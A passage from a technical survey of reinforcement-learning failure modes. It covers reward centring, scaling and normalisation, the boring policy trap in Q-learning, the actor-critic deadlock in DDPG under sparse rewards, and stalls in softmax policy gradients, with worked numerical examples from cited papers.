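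The common part of the values is the average reward divided by 1 − γ. Naik and colleagues remove it by centring the rewards, which means subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each one. At γ = 0.99, the values of A and B then become 1.01 and −1.01. If the designer adds a constant c to every reward, the average also rises by c, so the centred values stay the same. Naik and colleagues found that standard methods did much worse after such a shift, while methods with centring were unaffected. The benefit of centring also grew as γ approached 1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) also found that centring completely removed the harm from a large common offset.

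Estimating the average reward is harder when the agent collects data with one policy and learns about another, as Q-learning does. A running average then measures the reward of the policy that collects the data, and an error of k in the average shifts every value by k/(1 − γ). Naik and colleagues therefore adjust the average using the learner's prediction error, which also depends on the value of the next state.

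Centring, in which an agent subtracts its average reward, soon cancels any constant the designer has added, including an optimistic shift meant to encourage exploration. It is also unsafe as a general remedy when episodes can end, because subtracting the average shifts the rewards, which can change the best policy.

### How the size of rewards affects learning

Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the best policy, whether or not episodes end. In Q-learning with a table that starts at zero, it also multiplies every estimate by that number, so the greedy actions are the same at every step.

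When a neural network is trained with plain gradient descent, its weight updates are proportional to the error, so a learning rate that suits errors of around 1 may be far too high for errors of around 1,000. Adam avoids much of this problem, but it may need many more steps to reach values in the thousands.

Policy gradients are also proportional to the reward, because they depend on the advantage, which is how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that very large advantages make updates too aggressive and that tiny ones make them vanish. PPO's limit on each update helps prevent overly aggressive updates. Many programs also cap the gradient's overall size. If one cap covers both actor and critic, huge critic errors can use up most of it and leave the actor with hardly any update.

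The effect of an entropy bonus also depends on the scale of the rewards, because the agent weighs the bonus against the reward. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between rewards of 1 and 0, with an entropy coefficient β of 0.1. The best policy for the reward plus the bonus takes each action with probability proportional to exp(r/β), so it picks the better one 99.995 per cent of the time. If the designer divides the rewards by 10 and leaves β alone, this falls to 73 per cent, even though the best policy for the reward alone is unchanged.

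### Clipping and normalising rewards

Early deep-learning agents for Atari games clipped every reward to between −1 and 1, so that the same learning settings would work for games with very different scores. Clipping is not a linear change, so it can alter the best policy. An agent that can collect either ten rewards of 1 or one reward of 100 should choose the 100, but after clipping the totals are 10 and 1. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016), from Google DeepMind, reports that clipping can produce qualitatively different behaviour. The paper replaces clipping with a method now called PopArt, without lowering overall performance.

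PopArt tracks the mean μ and the spread σ of the values that the network is trying to learn. The network produces a normalised output y, and the agent recovers the actual value as σy + μ. Whenever the mean and spread change to μ′ and σ′, the method also adjusts the last layer's weights w and bias c:

w′ = σw/σ′ and c′ = (σc + μ − μ′)/σ′

This adjustment keeps all the predicted values the same when the scale changes. Without it, each change would disturb everything the network had learned.

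*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested PopArt on a simple game called Catch, using the actor-critic agent A2C with 12 runs per setting. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, A2C scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it. With the original rewards, both versions scored above 0.97. With rewards divided by 1,000, both scored below 0.01, close to random play. PopArt helped only when rewards were too large. One possible reason it didn't help with small rewards is that normalisation methods often add a small constant to the spread to avoid dividing by zero, which can keep very small rewards small.

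Standard PPO code divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards, without subtracting the mean. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (2025) added this step to a basic policy-gradient agent. The scaling helped when the critic received 1 or 10 updates per round of training but made no significant difference when it received 100. The paper concludes that smaller rewards help mainly by reducing the critic's errors, so they are unnecessary when the critic gets enough training.

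Scaling may have done so little for PPO on OneMax because Nguyen and colleagues' agent already normalised its advantages, which largely cancels any rescaling in the actor's updates. Dividing the reward by n could then help mainly by making the critic's task easier. Nguyen and colleagues also tried PPO's standard reward normalisation and saw no noticeable improvement.

Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch mean μ from each advantage A and divides by the batch standard deviation σ:

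Ã = (A − μ)/(σ + ε)

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method often helps but changes the direction of the gradient, and that μ and σ are noisy when batches are small. If all actions in a batch are equally good, dividing by a small σ can also magnify noise, making random differences look as important as real ones.

Normalising whole returns removes a constant shift in the rewards only if every return covers the same number of steps. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) offers a proof that standard policy-gradient methods are unaffected by scaling or shifting when returns have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. In the proof, the shift adds the same amount to every return. But if b = −3 is added to each reward and there is no discounting, a return that covers 10 steps falls by 30 and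 one that covers 100 falls by 300, a difference that subtracting the mean can't remove.

Normalisation can make an otherwise harmless shift in rewards harmful. TD3+BC, a method for learning from fixed datasets, trains the agent both to choose actions with high Q-values and to imitate the actions in the data. It balances these aims by dividing the Q-value term by the average size of the Q-values. *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming* (2026) points out that a shift changes this average even when it leaves the ranking of actions alone. Suppose the average size is 10. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward at γ = 0.99 raises every Q-value by 100, so the average size becomes at least 90. The weight of the Q-value term then falls to a ninth or less, and the agent imitates the data much more closely. The paper's method avoids this by dividing by the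 average size of the advantages, which a shift doesn't affect in tasks that never end.

Normalising rewards throughout training isn't always best either. In *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026), agents learn to increase their empowerment, roughly how much their actions influence what happens later. Normalising the rewards made little difference in continuous control tasks. In Craftax-Classic, a survival game, normalising them throughout training significantly reduced the empowerment the agents achieved, and a schedule that varied the amount of normalisation over time worked better.

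### Noise and the boring policy trap

Noise can make a Q-learner choose a bad action because it overestimates the action's value, as in Murphy's example. It can also make the learner avoid a good action. Vivanti (2021), in *Can Q-learning solve Multi Armed Bantids?*, calls this second effect the boring policy trap.

Imagine a slot machine with two arms. The left arm always pays 0. The right arm pays 1 on average, but single payments vary with a standard deviation of σ = 2.5. If each pull is a separate episode, a Q-learner updates its estimate for the right arm as

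Q ← (1 − η)Q + ηr,

where η is the learning rate. The estimate never settles completely, because each new payment moves it. Its long-run variance v satisfies v = (1 − η)²v + η²σ², which gives

v = ησ²/(2 − η).

With η = 0.05, the estimate has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so it has to fall 2.5 standard deviations to drop below zero. If the agent kept pulling the right arm, the estimate would be below zero about 0.6 per cent of the time, so over a long run this would almost certainly happen at least once.

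Once the estimate for the right arm falls below 0, a greedy agent switches to the left arm. The left arm pays exactly 0 every time, so its estimate stays at 0. The estimate for the right arm stays below 0 because the agent no longer pulls it. An overestimate would not have lasted, because the agent would have kept pulling the right arm and corrected the mistake.

Vivanti ran 100 learners with these settings, starting them with estimates that favoured the right arm and slowly reducing their exploration. All 100 ended up on the left arm. In a milder version, the left arm's rewards also varied, with a standard deviation of 0.5 compared with 7 for the right arm. One learner moved to the left arm at episode 40 and didn't return until episode 320, when its estimates for the two arms switched order again.

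The update rule printed in the paper doesn't quite match these results. It adds the discounted value of future pulls, with γ = 0.95 in the first experiment. Under that rule, the estimate for the right arm would average 20, with a standard deviation of only 1.8, and the estimate for the left arm would fall towards 0 whenever the agent kept pulling it, so the trap would be extremely unlikely. The reported behaviour fits much better if each pull is a separate episode, as in the calculation above.

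Exploration lets the agent escape the trap, because an occasional random pull of the right arm updates that arm's estimated value. But if exploration fades while the learning rate stays constant, the agent can fall in again and stay there. A lower learning rate makes falling in much less likely. At η = 0.005, the estimate would have to drop by eight standard deviations. Vivanti, Sohlberg-Baris and colleagues (2019) note in *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* that this also slows learning. They add that limiting the influence of single rewards makes the trap harder to enter but also harder to leave.

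The paper's remedy is to add zero-mean random noise to the rewards of the less variable arm, which here is the left one. The left arm's estimate then also fluctuates, and when it falls below the right arm's, the agent switches back. With this change, most of the 100 learners ended up on the right arm. However, the noise contains no information about which arm is better, so it could also drive the agent away from the left arm if that were the better one.

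Vivanti and colleagues also suggest that neural networks have a built-in preference for predictable rewards, because their prediction errors are smaller when rewards vary less. In their experiment, learners on the left arm did make smaller errors. But this doesn't show that the network steers the agent to that arm. Standard training reduces errors on data the agent has already collected, and it doesn't reward the network for making the agent collect easier data.

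This kind of trap probably isn't what held DDQN back on OneMax, even though λ = 1 is the boring choice there. That choice always uses one evaluation, while larger populations vary in both how many they use and how well they succeed. DDQN's memory has room for a million steps, about twice as many as it collects in training, so it never discards its early experience with large populations. It also chooses actions at random 20 per cent of the time throughout training, so it would keep trying λ = 8 even after a run of unlucky results.

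## Rare rewards: how an actor and a critic stop each other from learning

An occasional random pull of the better arm is enough to free an agent from the boring policy trap. *The Problem with DDPG* (Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud, 2019) describes a different trap, in which the agent keeps earning the reward through random actions but never learns a policy that earns it. This happens when rewards are sparse and the agent chooses actions from a continuous range, such as how hard to push.

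### An actor that follows the critic's slope

DDQN finds its greedy action by comparing a handful of Q-values. A continuous range contains infinitely many actions, so DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor-critic agent that often failed on Mountain Car, trains a second network to choose. This actor gives a single action π(s) for each state, and the critic estimates Q(s,a). The actor's weights ψ change in proportion to

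∇π(s) · ∇ₐQ(s,a), evaluated at a = π(s).

In other words, the actor shifts its action in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises. The critic, in turn, learns towards the target

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′)),

without the second term if the episode has ended. Q-learning would use the highest Q-value at s′. DDPG uses the value of the actor's own choice there, which is only as good as the actor.

### A task that one small step solves

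In Matheron and colleagues' test task, an agent starts at position 0 on a line and can move up to 0.1 left or right on each step. The only reward is 1, for reaching any position below 0, which also ends the episode. Otherwise, the episode ends after 50 steps. Even a tiny first step to the left solves the task.

The researchers trained DDPG on it 10,000 times with different random seeds. With a common type of exploration noise, which starts each episode near zero and builds up slowly, 94 per cent of runs succeeded. They then switched to a scheme like ε-greedy, which took a random action on 10 per cent of steps and so gave any policy at least a 5 per cent chance of success on the first step of each episode. About 1 per cent of runs still failed after 100,000 training steps.

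In every failed run, the actor moved right by the full 0.1 from every position, even though its training data included rewards. Roughly one stored step in a thousand was rewarded, and the agent trained on 5,000 sampled steps after each failed episode, so it saw about half a dozen rewarded steps each time.

Runs were more likely to succeed when the first reward came early. In 63 per cent of runs it came within 50 steps, and all of those runs succeeded. When it came later, 96 per cent succeeded, and when it had not come in the first 1,600 steps, 87 per cent did. Some of this difference may be due to selection, because an untrained actor that happens to favour moving left will find the reward at once and also need little correction. But the actor also gets worse during the steps before the first reward.

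To show this, Matheron and colleagues removed the reward from the task, which made every true value zero, and trained the agent on random states and actions. The actor hardly moved at first, but in all ten runs it soon moved by the full 0.1 everywhere, to the left in some runs and to the right in others. This took about as many steps as the early period in which finding the reward matters most. It probably happened because an untrained critic is never perfectly flat, and the actor follows whatever accidental slope it has.

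### Round the loop

Suppose the actor has drifted to the right before the first reward. The critic now learns the values of that policy. If a random action of −0.04 takes the agent from position 0.05 to 0.01, one more small step left would earn the reward, and Q-learning would eventually give the action a value of γ. DDPG's target is γQ(0.01, 0.1), the discounted value of turning round and moving right, which is 0. The only actions with any value are those that earn the reward immediately:

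Q(s,a) = 1 if s + a < 0, and 0 otherwise.

Matheron and colleagues prove that this critic and this actor keep each other from changing. Every target already equals the critic's estimate, so the critic doesn't change. The critic's slope is zero around a = 0.1, so the actor doesn't change either. As long as the actor stays the same, so do the critic's targets.

The proof extends to other tasks with deterministic dynamics and sparse rewards that end the episode. Under any fixed policy, the value of an action is then γᴺr, where r is the final reward and N is the number of further steps needed to reach it. N is a whole number, so the value changes only in jumps. For example, if the agent is at 0.05 and will afterwards step left by 0.03 each time, every action between −0.05 and −0.02 leads to the reward one step later and is worth exactly γ, so the slope is zero across that range. Randomness in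 the dynamics would smooth the jumps, because a slightly longer step would then make success slightly more likely.

The loop also depends on the critic learning faster than the actor. If the actor learned fast enough to always choose the action with the highest value under the critic, DDPG would behave much like Q-learning.

### Giving a stuck agent perfect data

Matheron and colleagues tested whether ideal data would free a stuck agent. After 20,000 training steps, they let the optimal policy collect all new data in place of the agent. Runs that were already stuck did not recover.

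The actor's update uses only the state from each stored step, not the action or the reward. The critic's update uses the reward, but the critic has already fitted it. More exploration therefore can't by itself free an agent that is stuck, though it can help an agent find the reward before its actor drifts too far.

By this reasoning, about half of all runs should fail, since the actor drifts right half the time. Only about 1 per cent do. The proofs assume a critic that can represent a sharp step, but a neural network usually turns the step into a slope, which can lead the actor back to the left. Further training on actions worth zero flattens the lower part of that slope, however, and a network fitting a step may also overshoot. In one failed run, the critic's estimates at position 0 dipped between the actor's choice of 0.1 and the actions to the left, so the actor was at a local maximum,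 where any small change in its action would have lowered the estimated value.

An actor at an extreme action may also be stuck because of how its output is limited. Many actors keep their output within limits by passing it through the function tanh, which is nearly flat for large inputs. *Action-Increment-Constrained Policy Optimization for Smooth Online Adaptive Critic Flight Control* (2025) reports tanh inputs between 5 and 10 in a flight controller. The slope of tanh is below 0.001 in that range, so any gradient from the critic shrinks at least a thousandfold. *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found both conditions in a failed spacecraft controller, with torques near their limits and a critic that rated a wide range of actions about equally. The ideal-data test can't separate the two causes, because an actor in the flat part of tanh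 would also fail to learn from good data.

### Breaking the loop

Matheron and colleagues consider several remedies, each of which breaks one link in the cycle that stops the actor and critic from learning. A denser reward gives the critic a slope to learn, but it may also change which policy is best.

Another option is to search for the best action instead of following a slope. The DDPG-argmax variant samples 100 random actions in each state and moves the actor towards the one with the highest Q-value. A flat stretch or a dip in the Q-values doesn't matter, because the method compares values on both sides of it. Once the actor has changed, the critic's targets include the value of the better action, and the reward spreads back to earlier states. With this variant, the success rate on the line task quickly reached 100 per cent.

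This search becomes much harder with more dimensions. In one dimension, 100 random actions almost certainly include one in any given tenth of the range. With six joints to control, the chance that 100 random actions include one in a given tenth of every joint's range is about 1 in 10,000.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also solved the line task. It draws actions from a probability distribution and has an entropy bonus that keeps them varied, so both of its updates use the critic's estimates at a spread of actions. Stochastic policies can still stall in flat regions of their own, however. CACLA, an older method, uses a critic that estimates the value of states instead of actions, and moves its actor towards any action that turned out better than expected. Its actor therefore learns from the action in the data, which DDPG's actor update doesn't use. Matheron and colleagues suggest a similar rule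 for DDPG but don't report testing it. They also warn that state values can be harder for a network to learn.

TD3, a widely used successor to DDPG, has two critics and updates its actor less often. These changes reduce the overestimation of values, but TD3 keeps the same basic updates for actor and critic, so the argument applies to it too.

The deadlock's importance in larger tasks is less clear. Matheron and colleagues trained a simulated cheetah that earned a reward of 2 on each step when its speed was above 2, and nothing otherwise. DDPG-argmax did better than DDPG over six seeds. To rule out poor exploration as the cause, they let a good pre-trained policy, which scored above 1,950 out of 2,000, run one episode in every 20. DDPG improved a lot but still did not solve the task, while DDPG-argmax performed about the same. They conclude that the actor's update is DDPG's main weakness,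 though DDPG's improvement shows that a shortage of good data also limited it.

*ETGL-DDPG* (2024) attributes the failure more to the data. It argues that noise drawn separately at each step doesn't keep the agent exploring in one direction for long, and that uniform sampling from memory seldom picks a rewarded step. Both points are plausible for long tasks, but neither explains the runs that stayed stuck even when trained on optimal data.

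### Relaxing a crystal with a cost per step

Even a reward given on every step can produce flat values. *Acceleration of Crystal Structure Relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Trukhan, Mazhnik and Oganov, 2025) trained TD3 to move the atoms of a distorted crystal until the forces on them nearly vanished. One reward, called "step", was −1 on every step until the largest force fell below a threshold, and 0 on the final step. The value of an action then depends only on how many penalized steps remain before the end. With γ = 0.99, it is −9.56 for 10 such steps and −10.47 for 11, with no possible values in between. If the policy never finishes, every action in every state has a value of −100. The penalty on each step changes the height of the plateaus but leaves them flat.

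The step reward measures exactly what the researchers wanted to minimise, yet agents trained on it needed about 79 steps at best, the same as agents rewarded for reducing the logarithm of the largest force. Results with the step reward also depended heavily on the type of exploration. The table shows the largest remaining force, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, at the best point of learning curves averaged over five runs.

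| Reward | Noise added to the state | Noise added to the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Minus the largest force | 8.9 | 2.8 |
| Minus the logarithm of that force | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Step | 1.6 | 63.5 |

Noise on the actions shifts each atom independently and breaks the crystal's symmetry, which makes the agent less likely to reach the end of an episode. Noise on the state preserves the symmetry because it applies the same rotation and rescaling to all the forces the network receives. Trukhan and colleagues suggest that agents trained with action noise and the step reward reached the end of an episode too late and got stuck in the loop that Matheron and colleagues had described.

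The pattern fits this explanation, but the researchers say they have not verified it. The results also varied greatly between runs. The best run with the step reward and action noise got the force down to 0.048, as low as almost any other run. A trap that catches only some runs would produce this kind of variation, but five runs are too few to establish that this happened. Repeating the ideal-data test on the failed runs would be more informative.

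The remedy was to train first on a smoother reward, so that the agent learned to finish episodes, and then switch to the step reward while gradually tightening the force threshold. On a single aluminium structure, the agent then matched the conjugate gradient method, a classical optimiser. On a mixed set of structures, the switch did not reliably help. SAC did worse than TD3 here, even though it escapes the deadlock on the line task. However, this version of SAC randomised only how far each atom moved, not the direction, so it explored less than SAC normally would.

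### False peaks in a learned critic

Actors can also get stuck when rewards are frequent, if the critic has several peaks. Jain, Kosaka and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Suboptimality of Deterministic Policy Gradients in Complex Q-Functions*, created such cases by restricting the actions of simulated robots. Only actions inside certain regions had any effect, which left separate peaks with poor actions between them. They measure how badly the actor is stuck in a state by the gap

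Δ(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − Q(s, π(s)).

The gap can help to tell a deadlocked agent from one that has finished learning, since the critic's error is small in both cases. In the line task, the stuck agent has a gap of 1 at position 0, where the critic already rates a step left above the actor's choice. But at 0.15 no single step reaches the reward, so all the estimates are 0 and the gap is also 0. A small gap therefore doesn't prove that the actor is right, because the critic may not have learned the value of a better action.

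Jain and colleagues train several actors in sequence. Once one actor has found an action a†, the next climbs a modified critic,

Ψ(s,a) = max{Q(s,a), Q(s,a†)},

which raises everything worse than a† to the same level and so removes the lower peaks. The agent then takes whichever proposed action has the highest Q-value. Levelling the ground creates the very flatness that stalls an actor, so the researchers train smooth approximations of Ψ to restore a slope.

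To test whether a better critic would be enough, they also trained an agent with three actors until it performed well, then removed the two extra ones. Performance dropped sharply, so the remaining actor had not found the best actions even with a good critic. Periodically resetting the network's weights did not help TD3 in a grid-world mining task. SAC did better than TD3 but worse than TD3 with the extra actors. Extra actors did not improve performance on the ordinary, unrestricted robots.

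*Neural Actor-Critic Methods for Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman PDEs* (2025) reports a similar split in a control problem with a known solution. The critic's mean squared error settled at around 0.0005, while the actor's stayed at around 3.35. In another run, the actor and critic came extremely close to the true solution about 105 epochs into training, then moved to a false one. This mechanism can therefore make an actor lose a good policy as well as keep it from finding one.

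In *Actor-Free Continuous Control via Structurally Maximizable Q-Functions*, Korkmaz, Bhuwania and colleagues (2025) remove the actor. Their network outputs a set of actions for each state, called control points, and estimates a value for each. The Q-value of any other action is a weighted average of those values, so it can't exceed the highest of them. The agent finds its greedy action by comparing the control points, much as DDQN compares its discrete actions.

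On a restricted version of the cheetah, this method scored 4,358 on average, compared with 2,277 for TD3. On a restricted hopping robot it scored 1,974 compared with 1,407, but the ten runs varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. A much simpler method, which forces the critic to have a single peak, scored slightly higher on the cheetah, with 4,867. The new method did about as well as TD3 on most standard tasks, but clearly worse on a four-legged robot.

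Na and Lee (2026), in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing*, keep the actor but stop using the critic's slope. They add random noise of size σ to the actor's action, compute the critic's values for the resulting actions, and move the actor towards those with higher values. They also average the critic's targets over the same kind of noise.

Whether this works across a flat stretch depends on σ, the standard deviation of the noise. In the line task, if σ = 0.05, an actor stuck at 0.1 is two standard deviations from the rewarded actions. About 2 per cent of its noisy actions then earn the reward, and the averaged value has a slope of about −1.1, which is steep enough for the actor to follow. If σ = 0.01, the rewarded actions are ten standard deviations away and the slope is effectively zero.

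Na and Lee compared their method with DDPG on seven simulated control tasks, using five runs each. With rewards that change in steps, their method scored higher on six tasks, including a walking robot (79.5 versus 12.5), but lower on a humanoid (144 versus 580). With the usual smooth rewards, it scored lower on five of the seven. When the critic's slope is reliable, replacing it with noisy comparisons can hurt performance more than it helps.

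## Policy gradients: why learning stalls near a mediocre policy

DDPG's actor gets stuck where its critic's value estimate doesn't change with the action. Agents that assign a probability to each action, as PPO does, have a different problem. The gradient gives very little weight to actions they rarely take, so learning can nearly stop even when the agent is given the exact value of every action.

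### The push on each action

Consider a task with one state and one choice per episode. The agent keeps an adjustable number θ(a), called a logit, for each action, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(a) = exp(θ(a)) / Σ exp(θ(b))

The expected reward is J = Σ π(b)r(b). Raising θ(a) slightly increases π(a) at the rate π(a)(1 − π(a)) and reduces each other π(b) at the rate π(a)π(b). Adding up the effects on J gives

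∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) [ r(a) − r̄ ],

where r̄ is the average reward under the current policy. Each update adds η times this push to the logit.

Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and the agent takes them with probabilities 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The average reward is 0.794, so the pushes are

- 0.01 × 0.206 = 0.0021 for the best action,
- 0.98 × 0.006 = 0.0059 for the second-best,
- 0.01 × (−0.794) = −0.0079 for the worst.

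The second-best action's logit rises nearly three times as much as the best action's. Since probabilities depend on the differences between logits, the best action becomes even rarer.

This happens because the worst action pulls the average just below 0.8, which makes the second-best action better than average. If the agent never took the worst action and chose the second-best 99 per cent of the time, the average would be 0.802 and the second-best action's push would be negative.

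The gap between the top two rewards matters a great deal. The table keeps the same starting probabilities and varies only the second-best reward. The last column gives approximate values for a learning rate of 0.4.

| Second-best reward | Push on best | Push on second-best | Updates until the best action is the most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0050 | 0 | 350 |
| 0.8 | 0.0021 | 0.0059 | 1,500 |
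| 0.95 | 0.0006 | 0.0088 | 18,000 |

With a smaller gap, the agent loses less reward on each step of the stall, but the stall lengthens by a larger factor, so the total loss grows. It rises from about 300 units of reward in the second row to about 900 in the third.

For three actions, Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that the best action's probability reaches its lowest point no later than the moment when

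π(1)/π(3) ≥ (r(2) − r(3)) / (2(r(1) − r(2))).

With rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the best action has to be twice as likely as the worst, and raising the second-best reward to 0.95 increases the required ratio to 9.5.

The formula also shows that punishing the worst action more harshly can slow learning. Changing its reward from 0 to −5 roughly quadruples the wait in the middle row, because each rare mistake then pulls the average down further. Adding a constant to all three rewards doesn't change these exact pushes, because it cancels in r(a) − r̄.

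### Guaranteed to converge, eventually

Mei and colleagues also proved that this method converges to the best policy. The proof assumes exact gradients, a separate logit for every state and action, and a suitably small learning rate. For tasks with several states, it also assumes that training can start from any state. With a single state, the shortfall in reward after t updates is at most 5/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training.

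However, c can be tiny. In the worked example it is about 0.0086, so the theorem guarantees a shortfall below 0.1 only after about 670,000 updates. The agent reaches that level in about 1,500, so the bound is very loose here. Learning is much slower from other starting points. With rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, Mei and colleagues started one run at probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, and it came close to the best policy within 100 updates. When they swapped the first two probabilities, the agent first moved towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 updates to leave it. In a simulation with five actions, the agent spent about 8 million updates near a poor policy.

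Starting with equal probabilities solves the problem in a one-state task, because c is then at least one divided by the number of actions. It does not solve it in general. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, built a chain of states with at most three actions each, where the agent starts with equal probabilities, training starts equally often from every state, and the gradients are exact. The number of updates needed to get within 0.07 of the best average value is still at least

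(c₁/η) |S|^(2^(c₂/(1−γ))),

where |S| is the number of states and c₁ and c₂ are constants. That is an exponential inside an exponent.

Each main state in the chain takes at least roughly the time of the state two places earlier raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, if one state takes 1,000 updates, the states two, four and six places later take at least about 32,000, 5.6 million and 13 billion. However, the proof requires the number of states to be at least a constant times (1 − γ)⁻⁶, which is a trillion at γ = 0.99 before counting the constant. The result rules out a general guarantee of fast learning, but we can infer little from it about how often ordinary tasks behave this way.

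### How sampling can make a mistake permanent

The natural policy gradient corrects for the way softmax shrinks updates to the logits of rare actions. In a one-state task with exact gradients, it adds ηr(a) to each action's logit. The best action's logit therefore always gains the most, and the shortfall in expected reward shrinks exponentially.

Real agents have to estimate the gradient from the actions they sample. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) showed in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* that this reverses the ranking of the methods. The sampled natural gradient adds ηr(a)/π(a) to the logit of the sampled action and leaves the other logits unchanged. This update is correct on average, but when all rewards are positive, it raises the probability of any action the agent samples, even a poor one. The agent then samples that action more often and reinforces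 it again.

Their explanation uses the committal rate, which measures how fast π(a) would approach 1 if the agent happened to draw action a every time. If εₜ is the probability of drawing any other action at step t, the chance of never drawing one is the product of all the terms (1 − εₜ), which is above zero only if the εₜ have a finite sum. Under the ordinary softmax gradient, εₜ shrinks like 1/t, whose sum is infinite, so the agent is certain to try another action eventually. Under the natural gradient, εₜ shrinks exponentially, so the sum is finite and the agent may never try another action.

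With rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, equal starting probabilities and η = 1, there is about a 25 per cent chance that the agent only ever draws the second-best action.

Mei and colleagues proved that this trade-off applies generally to agents that learn only from their own sampled actions. An algorithm can be certain to find the best policy, with a shortfall that shrinks no faster than 1/t, or it can learn faster and risk never finding that policy. They use this to explain why results vary so much between random seeds, and they propose training several copies and using the best. If one run in four failed, five independent runs would all fail about once in a thousand times.

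PPO is often described as related to the natural gradient. Premature commitment may therefore have contributed to its failures on OneMax, but nobody has tested this. The 2021 proofs also assume that each action always gives the same reward.

Later work allows noisy rewards. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the ordinary sampled softmax gradient converges to the best action with any constant learning rate. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends this result to policies whose logits are linear functions of shared features, if the features meet certain conditions.

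These theorems do not limit how long learning can take. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, examines the reward lost during learning. He describes an earlier lower bound for a continuous-time version of the algorithm, in a task like the worked example, where one action has reward 1, another has 1 − Δ and the rest have 0. If the learning rate is a large enough multiple of Δ², the total reward lost grows in proportion to the number of steps, even over long runs.

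Lattimore also proves that very small learning rates avoid this. For a gap of 0.2, three actions and a million steps, his theorem requires a rate of about 0.00002. Even with the theorem's unstated constant set to 1, it bounds the loss at around 2 million, twice the most an agent could lose in that time. The guarantee therefore becomes useful only in much longer runs.

### Two rewards in a small grid

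Learning can also fail in tasks with several states, even when the gradients are exact. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) put an agent in the top left corner of a 5×5 grid with rewards at two other corners. Always going down leads to the better reward, and always going right leads to the worse. The researchers calculated every gradient exactly from the rules of the grid, but about 25 per cent of random starting policies still ended at the worse reward.

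The convergence theorem does not cover this case, because it requires training to start from every state and the agent always started in the same corner. An agent that has learned to go right almost never visits the squares on the way to the better reward, so its policy there hardly changes.

Ahmed and colleagues blended the weights of the two solutions in varying proportions and measured the return of each blend. The return was flat around each solution and fell sharply between them. This drop makes sense, because an agent that goes right half the time and down half the time tends to drift towards the corner between the two rewards and miss both. None of the small random changes they tried on the worse solution improved its return.

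With an entropy bonus, many small changes to the policy improved the objective at the worse solution, and a path without a deep valley connected it to the better one. When the researchers used the bonus early and gradually removed it, the share of failed runs fell to zero. However, they examined only one straight line between each pair of solutions, so a valley on that line doesn't rule out a path around it.

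The same effect appears in the worked example. With a bonus of weight τ, the agent behaves as if the reward for each action were r(a) − τ log π(a), which favours rare actions. At τ = 0.2, the push on the best action rises from 0.0021 to 0.011, and the push on the second-best falls from 0.0059 to −0.012. But the bonus also means that the agent would end up taking the best action only 73 per cent of the time, with an average reward of 0.94.

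Removing the bonus later in training corrects this bias. Mei and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that the bonus can be switched off once the best action is the most likely one, but in practice the designer doesn't know when that has happened.

Extra randomness does not help in every task either. Ahmed and colleagues trained simulated robots with different amounts of noise in their actions. Noisier policies reached final rewards two to eight times as high on a hopping robot and a walking one. On a running cheetah, every noise level led to a similar result, and the noise hardly changed the shape of the objective. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) describes a more basic obstacle in some chaotic control tasks. If nearby trajectories separate faster than discounting shrinks later rewards (at γ = 0.99, by more than about 1 per cent per step), the gradient of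 the objective may not exist.

### Leaving out the harmful actions

Entropy changes what the agent is trying to maximise. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, keep the objective and change the update. They multiply each action's contribution to the gradient by a weight between 0 and 1,

w(a) = σ( U(a) × (−log π(a)) / η ),

where σ is an S-shaped function, U(a) is the advantage r(a) − r̄, and η is now a temperature that controls how sharply the weight changes. The weight is high for a rare action that turns out well and close to zero for a rare action that turns out badly.

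At a temperature near zero, the method drops every action that is worse than average. In the worked example, this removes the worst action's contribution, leaving a push of 0.0020 on the best action and −0.0019 on the second-best, so the agent starts to leave the mediocre policy at once.

For this version, Mei and Osband prove a limit on how long the agent stays near a poor action j:

4K / (Δε) × log( π(j)/π(1) )

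K is the number of actions, Δ is the gap between the best reward and that of j, and ε is the probability of taking any action other than j. They describe the bound as logarithmic, and it is logarithmic in the ratio π(j)/π(1). But it also contains 1/ε, so starting from a policy with ε 100 times smaller makes the bound more than 100 times larger. The bound also applies only while the probability of the best action is at least ε/K.

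The proof treats each logit separately. When states share parameters, the researchers give an exact counterexample in which the method stops at a suboptimal policy. In a test on handwritten digits, a neural network trained with the method still recovered from bad starting points faster than one trained with the ordinary gradient.

Stalls can also get worse as the number of actions grows. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2026) study systems that learn from logged data, such as recommenders choosing among up to a million items. They show that maximising the usual estimates of a policy's reward can produce plateaus whose length grows in proportion to the number of actions, as well as exponentially many poor local optima. They recommend maximising a weighted sum of log π(a) instead, which has no suboptimal local maxima when the logits are linear.

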